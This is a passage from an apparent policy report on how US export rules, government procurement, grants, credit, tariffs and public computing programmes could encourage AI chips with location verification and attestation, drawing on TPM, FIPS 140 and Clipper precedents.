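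By November 2026 the Senate version of the annual defence bill included the Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had discussed the chip bills with lawmakers but not endorsed them. Support grew after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a woman whom US officials suspected of spying for China. Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that House leaders of both parties wanted chip restrictions in the final defence bill, and that revised wording was circulating on 1 December.

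Congress was still considering the measures on 3 December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The mood in Congress favoured restrictions, and one of the companion bills would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Lawmakers therefore have little reason to work on making the promise of larger shipments binding.

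### The H200 rule of January 2026

While Congress debated verification, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its rules for one group of chips without requiring it. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial for sales of H200-class chips to China and Macau with case-by-case review. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, since exporters seldom apply when they expect a refusal.

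To qualify, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must also certify that:

- American customers will not wait longer for chips as a result;
- production for China will not take factory capacity from chips of the same or a more advanced generation for American users;
- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the number shipped to users in the United States;
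- the customer will screen its own users and keep out forbidden ones.

An independent American laboratory must then test a sample from each shipment. This is the closest any current rule comes to inspecting a feature of the chip, but the laboratory checks only that the chip performs as the application describes, and no faster. These conditions do not require the chip to report its location once it reaches China.

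The rule discourages chipmakers from adding such a feature, because its summary limits the lighter review to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Under that wording, a new H200-class chip designed afterwards with better security would not qualify. By contrast, Burga's plan would describe the security features BIS wants and leave chipmakers to design them.

The rule also treats Chinese companies differently depending on where the chips go. A Shanghai-based company can be considered for H200s to use in China, but its application for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. The lighter review covers only chips exported from the United States, not re-exports from other countries. This restriction makes sense if officials want an American laboratory to examine every shipment, and it suits the separate 25% tariff on these sales, but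 it has little to do with how well anyone could track the chips afterwards. Approval did not guarantee delivery. Lau and colleagues report that none of the chips Commerce had approved for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026 had shipped.

### The rules after March 2026

In March 2026 the administration drafted another worldwide scheme, which it later withdrew. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s, Nvidia chips much newer than the H200, would have had a lighter review. Like the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception, this lighter review depended on order size. A smuggler can get under a size limit by dividing an order among several companies, so the limit works only if officials can recognise that those companies are connected.

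The interim rule of 19 November 2026 focuses on who uses the chips. It sets a 12 million TPP threshold for data centres that serve companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several sites, because the total includes linked data centres. The total also includes work that someone else does for a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a non-Chinese customer training a model for a Chinese company.

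An existing data centre above the threshold has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, is exempt if the operator or supplier files a report. This exemption depends on how the customer uses the computing power, but the rule requires only a statement of that use and doesn't require the chip to measure it.

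When BIS reviews licences for the five newly restricted countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), it will consider each application's effect on national security and how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with BIS. A careful company in a country with weak enforcement could therefore find it harder to get a licence than a careless company in a country with stronger enforcement. Companies headquartered in the United States file monthly reports instead of applying for a licence. According to National Law Review, these reports list the parties, the product, its quantity and its destination. BIS can use them to see where the chips were supposed to go, but not to check where they are six months later.

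The UAE has separate terms. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that most shipments there need a licence but have a presumption of approval. No licence is needed if BIS has approved the recipient and all the users by name. These terms preserve the favourable treatment that BIS gave the UAE in July 2026. Because that treatment comes from relations between governments, a buyer there has less reason to accept location checks.

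### What current rules reward

The table sets out what each measure offers and what a buyer or chipmaker has to do to get it.

| Measure | Lighter treatment | What earns it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule | Quota for one company above its whole country's cap | Vetting, including proof that chips stayed in place | Never enforced, rescinded |
| Burga's amendment | 26.9 million TPP instead of 3.2 million | A certified security feature | Not adopted |
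| Chip Security Act, July 2025 draft | Possibly faster licences | An enhanced security mechanism | Revised versions before Congress |
| H200 rule | Case-by-case review | Limited performance, plus certifications | In force |
| March 2026 draft | Lighter review | An order of up to 1,000 GB300s | Withdrawn |
| November rule, five countries | No licence | US headquarters, plus monthly reports | In force |
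| November rule, UAE | No licence, or a presumption of approval | A named approval, or location in the UAE | In force |

None of the chip rules in force formally rewards a security feature. The H200 rule rewards lower performance. Still, export rules can influence how companies design chips. Nvidia has developed several products for China, including the H20, to fit below American performance limits. It would probably consider a verification feature too if that opened a large enough market, though it already knew how to make a slower chip and would have to prove that a security feature works.

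A buyer might still get some informal credit for verification. Officials review most applications case by case, so a Malaysian neocloud could support its application by offering regular proof of its chips' locations. A sensible official would take that into account, but the rule doesn't guarantee that it will help, and the neocloud can't know in advance how much it will. Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what factors it will consider when reviewing data-centre licences. Until public comments close on 19 January 2027, chipmakers and buyers can ask BIS to make verification one of them.

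These rules have a reasonable basis. BIS may trust an American cloud company because American courts can punish it, which is a stronger safeguard than a location check that a hostile owner might defeat. Nationality and paperwork are also easier to assess today than a new security feature. But a foreign company can't move its ultimate parent to the United States just to buy chips more easily, so if BIS wants that company to install verification, it will have to offer a benefit the company can earn by doing so.

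### Rewards that may not last

Even a generous reward will have little effect if companies expect BIS to withdraw it. BIS introduced its first chip controls in October 2022, then changed them or announced major changes at least six times by November 2026.

Uncertainty about whether an export rule will last matters more for features that take longer to develop. Suppose a chipmaker can spend $100 million on a security feature that takes two years to develop, after which an export rule favouring the feature would bring in an extra $60 million a year for four years. If the rule is certain to last, the chipmaker earns $240 million and should go ahead. If the rule has only a 60% chance of surviving each year, the chance that it lasts until the end of the third year, when the first $60 million arrives, is 0.6³, or about 22%. The expected income over all four years is then only about $28 million.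 To break even, the chipmaker needs the rule to have about an 82% chance of surviving each year.

Software that checks location on existing chips is a much safer investment. If it takes two months and $1 million to develop, the same $60 million a year would repay that cost within a week of release. Unstable rules therefore favour checks that companies can add quickly over more secure hardware that takes years to develop. Burga's 60-day starting date for location checks fits this pattern. Companies would need a more durable promise to invest in metering and other features that require new hardware.

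BIS can also change its rules quickly. Commerce issued the November rule as an "interim final" rule, which let it skip much of the normal rulemaking process (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The H200 rule also took effect without prior public comment. This flexibility is useful when smugglers find a new route, but companies may learn of a change only when it takes effect.

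The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also answers to other parts of the government. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it said the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A chipmaker negotiating with BIS over a certificate would have to consider whether those bodies, or the next president, would respect the agreement.

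Companies may also worry that BIS will reinterpret its rules to cover what they have already done. The November rule did this for chip rentals by stating that existing controls already covered a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight reports that BIS advised companies that had violated the controls under this reading to disclose it themselves. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about past deployments "contestable". An owner of governed chips could fear that location and usage records kept for one purpose would later be used as evidence under a new interpretation.

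Congress could make a reward more stable by writing it into law, since BIS could not then remove it alone. Under the July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, Commerce "shall" require verification, but faster licensing is only a possibility. A buyer would need a reward at least as binding as the verification requirement, either a specified quota or a deadline for licence decisions, that applied as long as its chips passed the agreed checks.

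BIS could offer some of this protection without Congress by letting buyers keep the terms under which they bought a chip. The November rule gave existing data centres with Chinese customers only 90 days to obtain a licence, and shipments already in transit had 30 days under certain conditions. A future certificate could instead guarantee its terms for, say, five years, which would cover most of the hardware's working life, unless BIS found that the owner had diverted chips or someone had broken the security feature. BIS could then not tighten the terms on those chips each time it changed its policy, and its record so far suggests that it would be reluctant to agree to this.

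## Government procurement and rules for cloud providers

Governments can influence chipmakers as customers, as well as through export rules that limit where they can sell. A government can buy only computing power that runs on governed chips, or require its cloud suppliers to use them. No US, EU or UK procurement clause from 2025 or 2026 appears to require chip-level verification of AI accelerators, so the best evidence comes from earlier government purchases of computers and encryption.

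### How a large order can change a product

A big customer makes a new feature less risky to develop by guaranteeing some sales, and it can also settle which version everyone builds. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how buyers of products that must work together hold back while standards compete, then rush to adopt the likely winner. It attributes the failure of AM stereo radio largely to the lack of a dominant standard. A government order can help start widespread adoption of one standard.

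A verification feature required for government purchases may also reach other customers, because one product line is often cheaper than two. Suppose a chipmaker sells 1 million accelerators a year, 50,000 of them to the government. The feature costs $20 per chip, and running a second product line costs $50 million a year. Adding the feature to every chip would cost $20 million a year, while adding it only to the government's chips would cost $51 million.

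If the chipmaker earns $20,000 on each chip, losing 1,550 sales to customers who object to the feature would cancel the $31 million saving. That is about one in 600 of the chips it sells to private buyers. A fairly small government order can therefore spread a feature to other customers' chips if they ignore it, but the chipmaker will probably keep the feature in a separate government model if even a few of them refuse it.

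### Trusted platform modules

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small chip, usually on a computer's motherboard, that stores keys, passwords and digital certificates. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, wrote the TPM standard. Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006) reported that the US Army was about to require a TPM in every new computer and had bought Dell and Gateway laptops with TPMs that March.

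In July 2007, the Department of Defense's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* extended the requirement for a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) to new servers, desktops, laptops and handheld computers across the department, "where such technology is available". Anyone who bought a computer without a TPM when one was available had to justify it in writing.

Most of the PC market had already adopted TPMs. In Route Fifty's *Presumed sensitive* (2007), Brian Berger of Wave Systems, which sold TPM software, estimated that PC makers had sold 50 million computers with TPMs. He said the makers the government dealt with included TPMs as standard and built the cost into the normal price. Trusted Computing Group's *Enterprise Security* later put the total at more than 100 million and said large companies were also requiring TPMs in their tenders.

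The Defense Department probably reinforced this trend, but it is hard to say by how much. ITPro's *What is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)* attributes the spread of TPMs partly to support in Windows Vista. Microsoft later put much more pressure on ordinary buyers when it announced in June 2021 that Windows 11 would need a TPM (Practical 365, *Windows 11 TPM Requirement in Context*, 2022). PC makers depend much more on being able to run the next version of Windows than on defence contracts.

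Buyers may also never use a feature they are required to purchase. In December 2007, a buyer covered by the new TPM purchasing requirement wrote to a mailing list that security staff had blocked his order for a MacBook Pro until he could prove it had a TPM. Schroeder (2007), in *Re*, asked in reply what a TPM was worth if nobody used it. The department was buying them partly for future uses. According to NSA's *TPM Use Cases*, a 2014 instruction repeated the requirement because officials expected TPMs to become valuable for identifying devices and checking their software. Buyers of governed chips might worry more about an unused feature, since a government could later activate it.

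### Encryption that passes a federal test

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for encryption hardware and software. Independent laboratories test products against it, the government validates those that pass, and federal agencies must use validated encryption. The 2007 defence memo applied this requirement to data on laptops and other mobile devices. Even Microsoft's BitLocker, which came with some versions of Windows Vista, could not be approved for encrypting that data until it had passed.

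Agencies also used their combined buying power to lower the price. In June 2007 the government awarded ten contracts for validated encryption products, with volume discounts of up to 85%. State and local governments could buy on the same terms. *Procurement Initiative Secures DoD Computers, Saves Money* (2008) reported a senior defence official's claim that the programme had saved more than $92 million. The discount gave small public bodies a reason to choose validated encryption even if no federal rule required it.

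The National Research Council found that private companies often treat federal standards as a guide to best practice, even though they do not have to follow them. The encryption standard FIPS 140, for example, is useful to a bank because the bank may not be able to judge an encryption product for itself. The standard also lets suppliers design their own products, as long as the products pass its tests.

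CNAS recommends basing standards for AI chips on FIPS 140-3, the current federal standard for cryptographic modules. FIPS 140-3 has four security levels and covers physical attacks, which matters because an owner could open the machine to defeat a check. An agency could accept a lower level at first and require a higher one as chips improve. But testing takes time and AI chips change quickly, so an agency that waits for certification may end up buying an older generation. The National Research Council also warns that a formal standard can fix a technology's design too early.

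### The government's Clipper telephones

The Clipper chip, which gave the government a key to encrypted calls, shows how officials can use purchases to support a feature that private buyers dislike. AT&T had developed a device that encrypted telephone calls without giving the government a key. Officials persuaded the company to use Clipper instead by agreeing to buy a significant quantity, according to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011). A briefing that the FBI director sent to the White House proposed buying 9,000 of the devices for about $9 million (Sessions, 1993). At $1,000 each, they cost half as much as the secure telephones that agencies commonly used, so the government had a practical reason to want them.

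Even so, AT&T sold four different models, totaling 10,000 to 15,000 devices by early 1996, according to the National Research Council. Two had no Clipper chip, and the model with only Clipper went mainly to the US government. The order had paid for a government version without forcing private customers to accept it. Most of the government's devices sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, Blaze writes in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* on Flickr.

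A much larger order had some effect on suppliers. The NSA asked for bids on 750,000 Fortezza cards, which plugged into computers and let the government recover encryption keys. Netscape and Oracle announced that some of their products would support the cards. But private buyers could get similar cards without key escrow, so software support alone gave them little reason to choose Fortezza.

The government adopted Clipper's design as a federal standard despite overwhelmingly negative comments from industry and users. Unlike FIPS 140 and the TPM requirement, this standard was optional even for federal agencies. Requiring agencies to use it would have sold more Clipper telephones to the government but would not have made them more attractive to other buyers. Blaze also points out that Clipper needed special hardware at a time when software could encrypt data at almost no extra cost.

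TPMs and FIPS 140 succeeded partly because they fit what the industry was already selling. They also protected the owner, or at least did no harm if the owner ignored them, whereas a Clipper telephone always gave an outsider a way to decrypt calls. This suggests that procurement works best when it speeds up a change that private buyers already accept.

### Buying only verified computing

Attestation on AI chips is in a similar position to trusted platform modules (TPMs) in 2007. Nvidia's newest chips already support it, and it helps owners confirm that nobody has tampered with their software. Location verification is less appealing to owners because it mainly informs someone else, so a government order would probably spread attestation more easily than it would spread regular location reports.

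A procurement clause could follow the 2007 memo by requiring agencies to buy accelerators with attestation where it is available and to give a written reason for buying any others. Agencies could also extend an existing delivery test to accelerators. NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide* (2023) advises organisations to check that each new server has an active TPM and a certificate that matches its components, which could include an accelerator. The test would confirm what had arrived but not where it was a year later, though federal agencies are unlikely to smuggle chips. The main purpose would be to encourage chipmakers to build attestation into every chip.

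In January 2024, CNAS proposed "advance export market commitments", modelled on contracts in which a government guarantees a market for a product that does not exist yet, such as a new vaccine. The CNAS commitments would instead offer access to export markets, which would not require public money. CNAS's December 2024 paper recommends research funding, conditional export licences and technical standards, but not a purchasing requirement.

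A purchase guarantee need not be very expensive, because the government wants computing power anyway. If it buys 20,000 accelerators at $35,000 each and pays an extra $1,000 each for verification, this adds $20 million to a $700 million order. But a chipmaker with more orders than it can fill can sell unverified chips to another customer instead. Government orders would therefore have more influence on a chipmaker that is struggling to win customers than on Nvidia during a shortage.

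Buying jointly with allies would make the order larger and reduce the number of versions a chipmaker has to support. The 2007 encryption purchase is a small precedent, because NATO joined the group that agreed on the requirements. For chips, allied governments would also have to agree on who receives the results of the checks, since a European ministry may be willing to buy the same chip as the Pentagon but not to send the chip's location to the US government.

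### Requirements for cloud companies

Most government users will rent accelerators rather than buy them, so a purchasing rule would also have to cover cloud services. American agencies already require most cloud services to pass FedRAMP, a security review that requires FIPS-validated encryption. The government could add the use of governed accelerators to the review's requirements, and a provider that refused to comply would lose its authorisation to serve federal agencies.

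Large providers could comply without changing much. Amazon and Microsoft already run separate cloud regions for the US government, and they could install governed chips there and leave other customers' hardware unchanged. This would repeat what AT&T did with its Clipper model.

A procurement rule could cover all of a cloud provider's accelerators, including those not used for government work. Congress took this approach with Chinese telecommunications equipment. Since August 2020, section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019 has generally barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei or ZTE equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. Replacing every accelerator in a global cloud business would be harder than replacing some network equipment, so a similar rule for chips would probably have to start with new purchases.

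The closest existing rules come from export policy. In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a validated status for data centres abroad, which let approved operators receive advanced chips without a licence for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their customers and security and accept inspections. The Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, built on this status. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS also planned security conditions for storing the most advanced American AI models abroad, and wanted the large clusters that can train them built where diversion was less likely.

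These conditions carried a much stronger threat than losing federal customers, because an operator without validated status could have struggled to get chips for its foreign sites. They still fall short of a governed-chip mandate. Even the location checks for national operators did not require a particular kind of chip, and BIS's later remote-access rule focuses on who rents the computing power.

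### How far these rules would reach

A few companies buy a large share of all accelerators. Nvidia told investors in early 2025 that large cloud providers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Google and Amazon also use chips they design themselves.

Governments provide only a small part of cloud providers' revenue. In December 2022 the US Defense Department gave four providers contracts worth up to a combined $9 billion until mid-2028, or about $1.6 billion a year. Even if Amazon won all of that work, it would amount to only 1.5% of the roughly $108 billion in revenue its cloud business made in 2024. Other agencies buy cloud services too, but five times the defence spending would still be less than 8% of Amazon's cloud revenue, and much government cloud spending has nothing to do with AI.

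Suppose the large cloud companies run roughly 55 of every 100 accelerators and use about 5% of theirs for government work. A rule limited to government work would directly cover about three of the 100, while a rule that applied to everything the government's suppliers run would cover all 55. The table shows which accelerators each kind of rule would cover.

| Accelerators | Government work only | Everything a government supplier runs | All domestic cloud services |
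|---|---|---|---|
| Large US cloud, government customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large US cloud, private customers | No | Yes | Yes, at US sites |
| US neocloud without government contracts | No | No | Yes |
| AI developer's private cluster | No | No | No |
| Foreign neocloud | No | No | No |

The foreign neoclouds in the last row include the companies that worry export officials most. Large American cloud companies have little reason to smuggle chips, so a cloud rule could cover more than half of all accelerators while preventing very little diversion. Someone could also train a powerful AI model on a private cluster, which the rule would not cover.

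The indirect effect might be larger, because if the biggest customers all demanded a verification feature, chipmakers would probably build it into the chips they sell to neoclouds as well. But a foreign neocloud whose chips could respond to location checks would still have no duty to let them. That duty would have to come from export conditions or from vendor terms like those Nvidia has announced for its foreign partners.

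### Would sensitive customers move abroad?

A mandate that covers only domestic clouds could drive away the customers who care most about secrecy. A pharmaceutical company might worry about revealing its research, and a foreign government might not want American officials to know how much computing power it uses. Losing these customers is a reasonable concern, since German banks chose a local supplier in the 1990s when American browsers offered them only weak encryption.

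One reply is that moving is expensive. Suppose a customer expects to spend $10 million a year on cloud computing for four years. A foreign provider charges 5% more, which adds $2 million over the four years, and moving costs another $3 million. The customer will leave only if it values avoiding the checks at more than $5 million, or 12.5% of its original bill. A new customer has no moving costs, so it will choose the foreign provider if it values avoiding the checks at more than $2 million. American providers could therefore keep most of their current customers but lose future business, which would make the damage easy to underestimate at first.

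A foreign cloud provider may also depend on American chips. If export rules required the same checks on those chips, a customer would gain little by switching to that provider. Without such rules, a domestic mandate would put the strictest checks in the United States, where diversion is least likely, and give foreign providers a selling point. A customer could also choose a provider with Chinese chips, though performance might be worse.

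How many customers would leave also depends on what the checks reveal. Cloud companies usually let customers choose the region where their work runs, so an outsider who confirms that a chip is in Virginia learns almost nothing about the customer using it. Metering is more sensitive because it could show when a company is training a large model. A mandate to check only location would probably lose few commercial customers, though foreign governments that already distrust American cloud companies might object even to that.

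## Subsidies, tariffs and public computing

Governments can also lower the price of a governed chip by paying its maker or its buyer. Payments to makers help produce a working verification feature, while payments to buyers give them a reason to accept it. Paying makers is usually much cheaper because a chipmaker designs the feature once, whereas a buyer discount applies to every chip.

The table shows what some payments would cost on a $35 billion purchase of one million accelerators at $35,000 each. The loan covers the full price, and the buyer repays it in five equal yearly instalments.

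| Payment | Per chip | One million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Single research grant to a maker | $100 | $100 million |
| Cash inducement to buyers | $1,000 | $1 billion |
| Loan at two percentage points below the buyer's usual rate | $2,100 | $2.1 billion |
| Relief from a 25% tariff | $8,750 | $8.75 billion |

During a shortage, a chipmaker could raise its prices and keep much of any discount meant for buyers.

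### Grants to chipmakers

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip factories in the United States. For a decade, a company that takes the money may not expand its advanced chip production in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea by more than 5%. It must tell the Commerce Department about planned expansions, and the department can recover the whole award if the company breaks the terms.

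The Commerce Department can enforce such terms by contract because recipients have valuable American operations, receive the money in stages, and can't easily hide a new chip factory. A grant for a verification feature could work similarly, with the last payment due only after an independent laboratory has tried to break the feature.

The factory subsidies don't necessarily go to the company that designs the chips, however. TSMC won up to $6.6 billion for its plants in Arizona, but it makes chips to its customers' designs. If Commerce required security features in every accelerator from Arizona, Nvidia could order a version without them from Taiwan.

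Governments can also give up conditions they have negotiated. In August 2025 the US government turned Intel's remaining awards into a stake of about 10% in the company. It dropped its right to recover $2.2 billion it had already paid, but kept limits on Intel's expansion abroad. A verification condition would need similar political support to last.

CNAS proposes research grants through existing programmes. It argues that commercial security features generally can't stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, and that public money should go to difficult problems like this. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could fund early work, and the Microelectronics Commons, a Defense Department network, could build prototypes. The National Semiconductor Technology Center, created under the CHIPS Act, could run a "grand challenge" or smaller programmes on location verification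 and offline licensing. Another federal programme could develop tamper-proof casings.

This plan lost one of its main funders in August 2025, when Commerce moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the non-profit that ran the technology centre. It is unclear how much work on chip verification the other programmes have funded since. Simple location checks may not need grants, since Nvidia already offers them in Fleet Intelligence. Tamper resistance is a better use of the money, and AI companies want it anyway to protect their models from theft. But grants don't give buyers who dislike monitoring any new reason to accept it.

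### Credit for buyers abroad

The largest American effort to help foreign buyers is the American AI Exports Program, which began taking applications in April 2026. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), groups of companies propose complete packages of hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications. Officials promote the chosen packages abroad. They may also give them priority in licence reviews and refer them to federal lenders, but they do not guarantee a licence or a loan.

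Commerce chose 33 consortia from 78 applications in November, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. Faster licence reviews had become more valuable by then because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for most buyers in five more countries.

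The programme sets security terms, but none requires a chip to verify its location. Consortium members cannot come from a "country of concern" such as China, or be majority-controlled from one. The lead company must describe how the consortium will protect its software and AI systems, which American cybersecurity standards it will follow, and how it complies with export rules. These terms may protect the buyer from hackers, but they provide no way to detect whether a server has been moved out of Jakarta. The call's main test for hardware is that at least 51% of the value should be American, and even that is flexible.

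Commerce can change the call by publishing a notice, so it could add a verification term without a new law. It also announced a second route, open from 30 November, for consortia that form around a particular deal. A location check would be easier to add to this second route because the buyer and the data centre would already be known.

Much of the financing would come from the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the government's export lender. When it launched its ExportAI scheme in May, EXIM (2026) described "potentially billions in financing" for American AI exports. The bank has more than $100 billion in unused lending capacity, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. Alper and Nellis report that EXIM would offer insurance and loan guarantees for medium-term deals, and guarantees and direct loans for longer ones. *Trump administration moves to finance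 global adoption of US AI* notes that these are existing credit tools, not direct subsidies. They also depend on Congress, because the charter it renewed for EXIM in 2019 expires at the end of 2026.

Cheap credit is worth most to buyers who have trouble borrowing. Suppose an Indonesian neocloud normally pays 12% interest and EXIM lends to it at 7%. On the repayment terms used in the table, it would save $5,250 per chip. A large American cloud company that already borrows at 5% would save nothing. Cheap credit therefore wastes less money than a flat payment would on buyers who would choose governed chips anyway. It would still not reach smugglers, because their shell companies would struggle to pass a lender's checks.

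A lender also has reason to want location checks, because the chips may be collateral for the loan. EXIM could require monthly proof of the chips' location and treat failure to provide it as a breach of the loan agreement. The neocloud might object less to this than if an export official required it, since lenders routinely ask borrowers about collateral. But the requirement would normally end when the neocloud repaid the loan, after which it could move the chips anywhere.

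Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The call partly guards against this by favouring markets where American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. But applicants don't have to name a buyer, and the lead company must already have experience selling abroad, so some support will probably go to sales that would have happened without it.

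Rich Gulf states care more about getting chips than about credit. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that the UAE accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and committed to invest about $1.4 trillion in US energy and AI projects over a decade. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for two companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Washington therefore did not need to subsidise these buyers. Its March 2026 draft, since withdrawn, would have asked for similar investment from anyone building a very large cluster.

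### The 2026 tariff

In January 2026 the United States put a 25% tariff on certain AI chips and exempted most domestic uses. None of the exemptions depends on a security feature, but the government could add one that does.

The tariff covers very few products. Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* describes two narrow performance bands. The first, a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second, fits the H200. The second, a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 with bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200, fits AMD's MI325X. The H100's memory is too slow for the first band, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips are too fast for either.

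Even an H200 is exempt from the tariff if it goes to a US data centre that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. Startups with revenue under $1 billion are also exempt, as are research, repairs and public-sector uses. Partly because of these exemptions, importers paid little of the tariff on $143.2 billion of computer processing units brought into the country in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026).

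Outlook Business' *US Semiconductor Policy* explains that the tariff mainly targets H200-class chips that pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China. Washington uses the tariff to collect the 25% cut of H200 sales that Trump had demanded. Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) warns companies about limits on refunds, which importers can often claim when they re-export goods.

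The 25% tariff gives Washington a rare way to offer a Chinese laboratory a discount. The tariff on an H200 declared at $30,000 is $7,500. If the rate fell to 15% for chips that reported their location, the laboratory would save $3,000 on each. That might persuade a company with nothing to hide from American officials to accept location reporting, if Beijing allowed it. Most other foreign buyers can have their chips shipped directly from Taiwan without paying the tariff, so a lower rate would not benefit them.

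Tariff relief would mainly reward American data centres, and only if they lost their exemption from the semiconductor tariff. A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). A 25% tariff on imports in the first half of the year would have come to almost $36 billion. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) estimates that applying the tariffs to data centres would cost about $180 billion a year. That is more than double the almost $72 billion a year implied by those imports, so the estimate must allow for more products, higher tariffs or further growth. CCIA represents large technology companies that would pay much of the bill.

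Even the lower figure would give almost any American data centre a strong reason to choose verified chips. But the government would be threatening the wrong buyers with a very large cost. As with procurement rules, the main benefit would be indirect, if chipmakers responded by putting the feature in every chip.

Washington is already using tariff relief to get companies to build American factories. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants a broad chip tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. A January agreement with Taiwan would link better tariff treatment to verified growth in American production, and includes $250 billion of direct Taiwanese investment. A chipmaker that already avoids the tariff by building a factory gains nothing from a second exemption for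 verification.

Trade penalties can also target governments that tolerate smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens import restrictions, among other measures, against countries that let companies evade its November rule. A Malaysian neocloud with Chinese tenants might not care about such restrictions, but the Malaysian government would have more reason to inspect local data centres itself, because the country sells many other electronics to the United States.

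### Publicly funded computing

A government can also buy or rent accelerators and give people cheap access to them. Users never possess the chips, so they cannot smuggle them, and the operator can see who is using what. This makes oversight easy even with ordinary chips. None of the three main programmes appears to require chips that prove their location.

- The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives computing time to researchers and teachers based in the United States, who apply with a description of their project.
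- The European Union's AI factories are publicly funded supercomputing centres with support staff. Startups and small companies can use them free for civilian work. One type of grant offers up to 50,000 hours on a single accelerator, about what 70 accelerators provide in a month.
- India pays up to 40% of the cost of computing time for approved startups, researchers and public bodies. By late 2025 it had arranged access to more than 38,000 accelerators, at about 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour. Private cloud companies own most of these accelerators.

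Most people who use the American and European programmes want computing time they couldn't otherwise afford. A university laboratory that has already described its project to a funding agency is unlikely to mind a location check, and it would not have bought a smuggled server anyway. These programmes may keep some startups from renting from careless operators, but they are small. India's subsidised accelerators combined would make up less than half of a leading developer's cluster.

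India's approach is more promising because it brings customers to private cloud companies, some of which might otherwise rent to anyone. At these prices the subsidy is worth about 50 cents an hour, so an accelerator rented to subsidised users 70% of the time would bring in about $15,000 of public money over five years, much more than any cash inducement considered so far. India could make verified chips a condition of joining the scheme. This would give a provider a good reason to accept them, though it could still keep unverified chips elsewhere.

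Gomes proposes something similar for poorer countries. Development banks, bilateral agreements or special funds would help pay for governed chips in public health systems, farm advice services and education. Regional bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN would run the checks and settle disputes, so that ministries would not have to report to the US government. Smaller countries would share experts and equipment through joint organisations like those that distribute internet addresses.

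Development bank funding of governed chips for public clinics and schools would reach buyers who might otherwise choose Huawei for its easier financing. It would also fund a market for governed chips in countries where one barely exists. But smugglers get most of their chips elsewhere, and many clinics and schools could rent a service for less than the cost of their own hardware. The bank would also have to set verification requirements that any chipmaker could meet, because China is a World Bank shareholder and would probably object to a specification that only American chips could satisfy.

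### Trade law and Chinese subsidies

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules prohibit subsidies that depend on exporting goods or on using domestic goods instead of imports. The American AI Exports Program promotes exports and favours American hardware, so rivals could challenge some of its support on both grounds. Export loans have some protection if their interest rates follow an agreement among mostly rich countries, but this limits how low the rates can be. A payment for any accelerator that passed the same checks, wherever it was made, would be easier to defend.

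The legal risk is probably small in practice. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses can block the ruling by appealing. Retaliation is a bigger danger, because China can increase its own subsidies.

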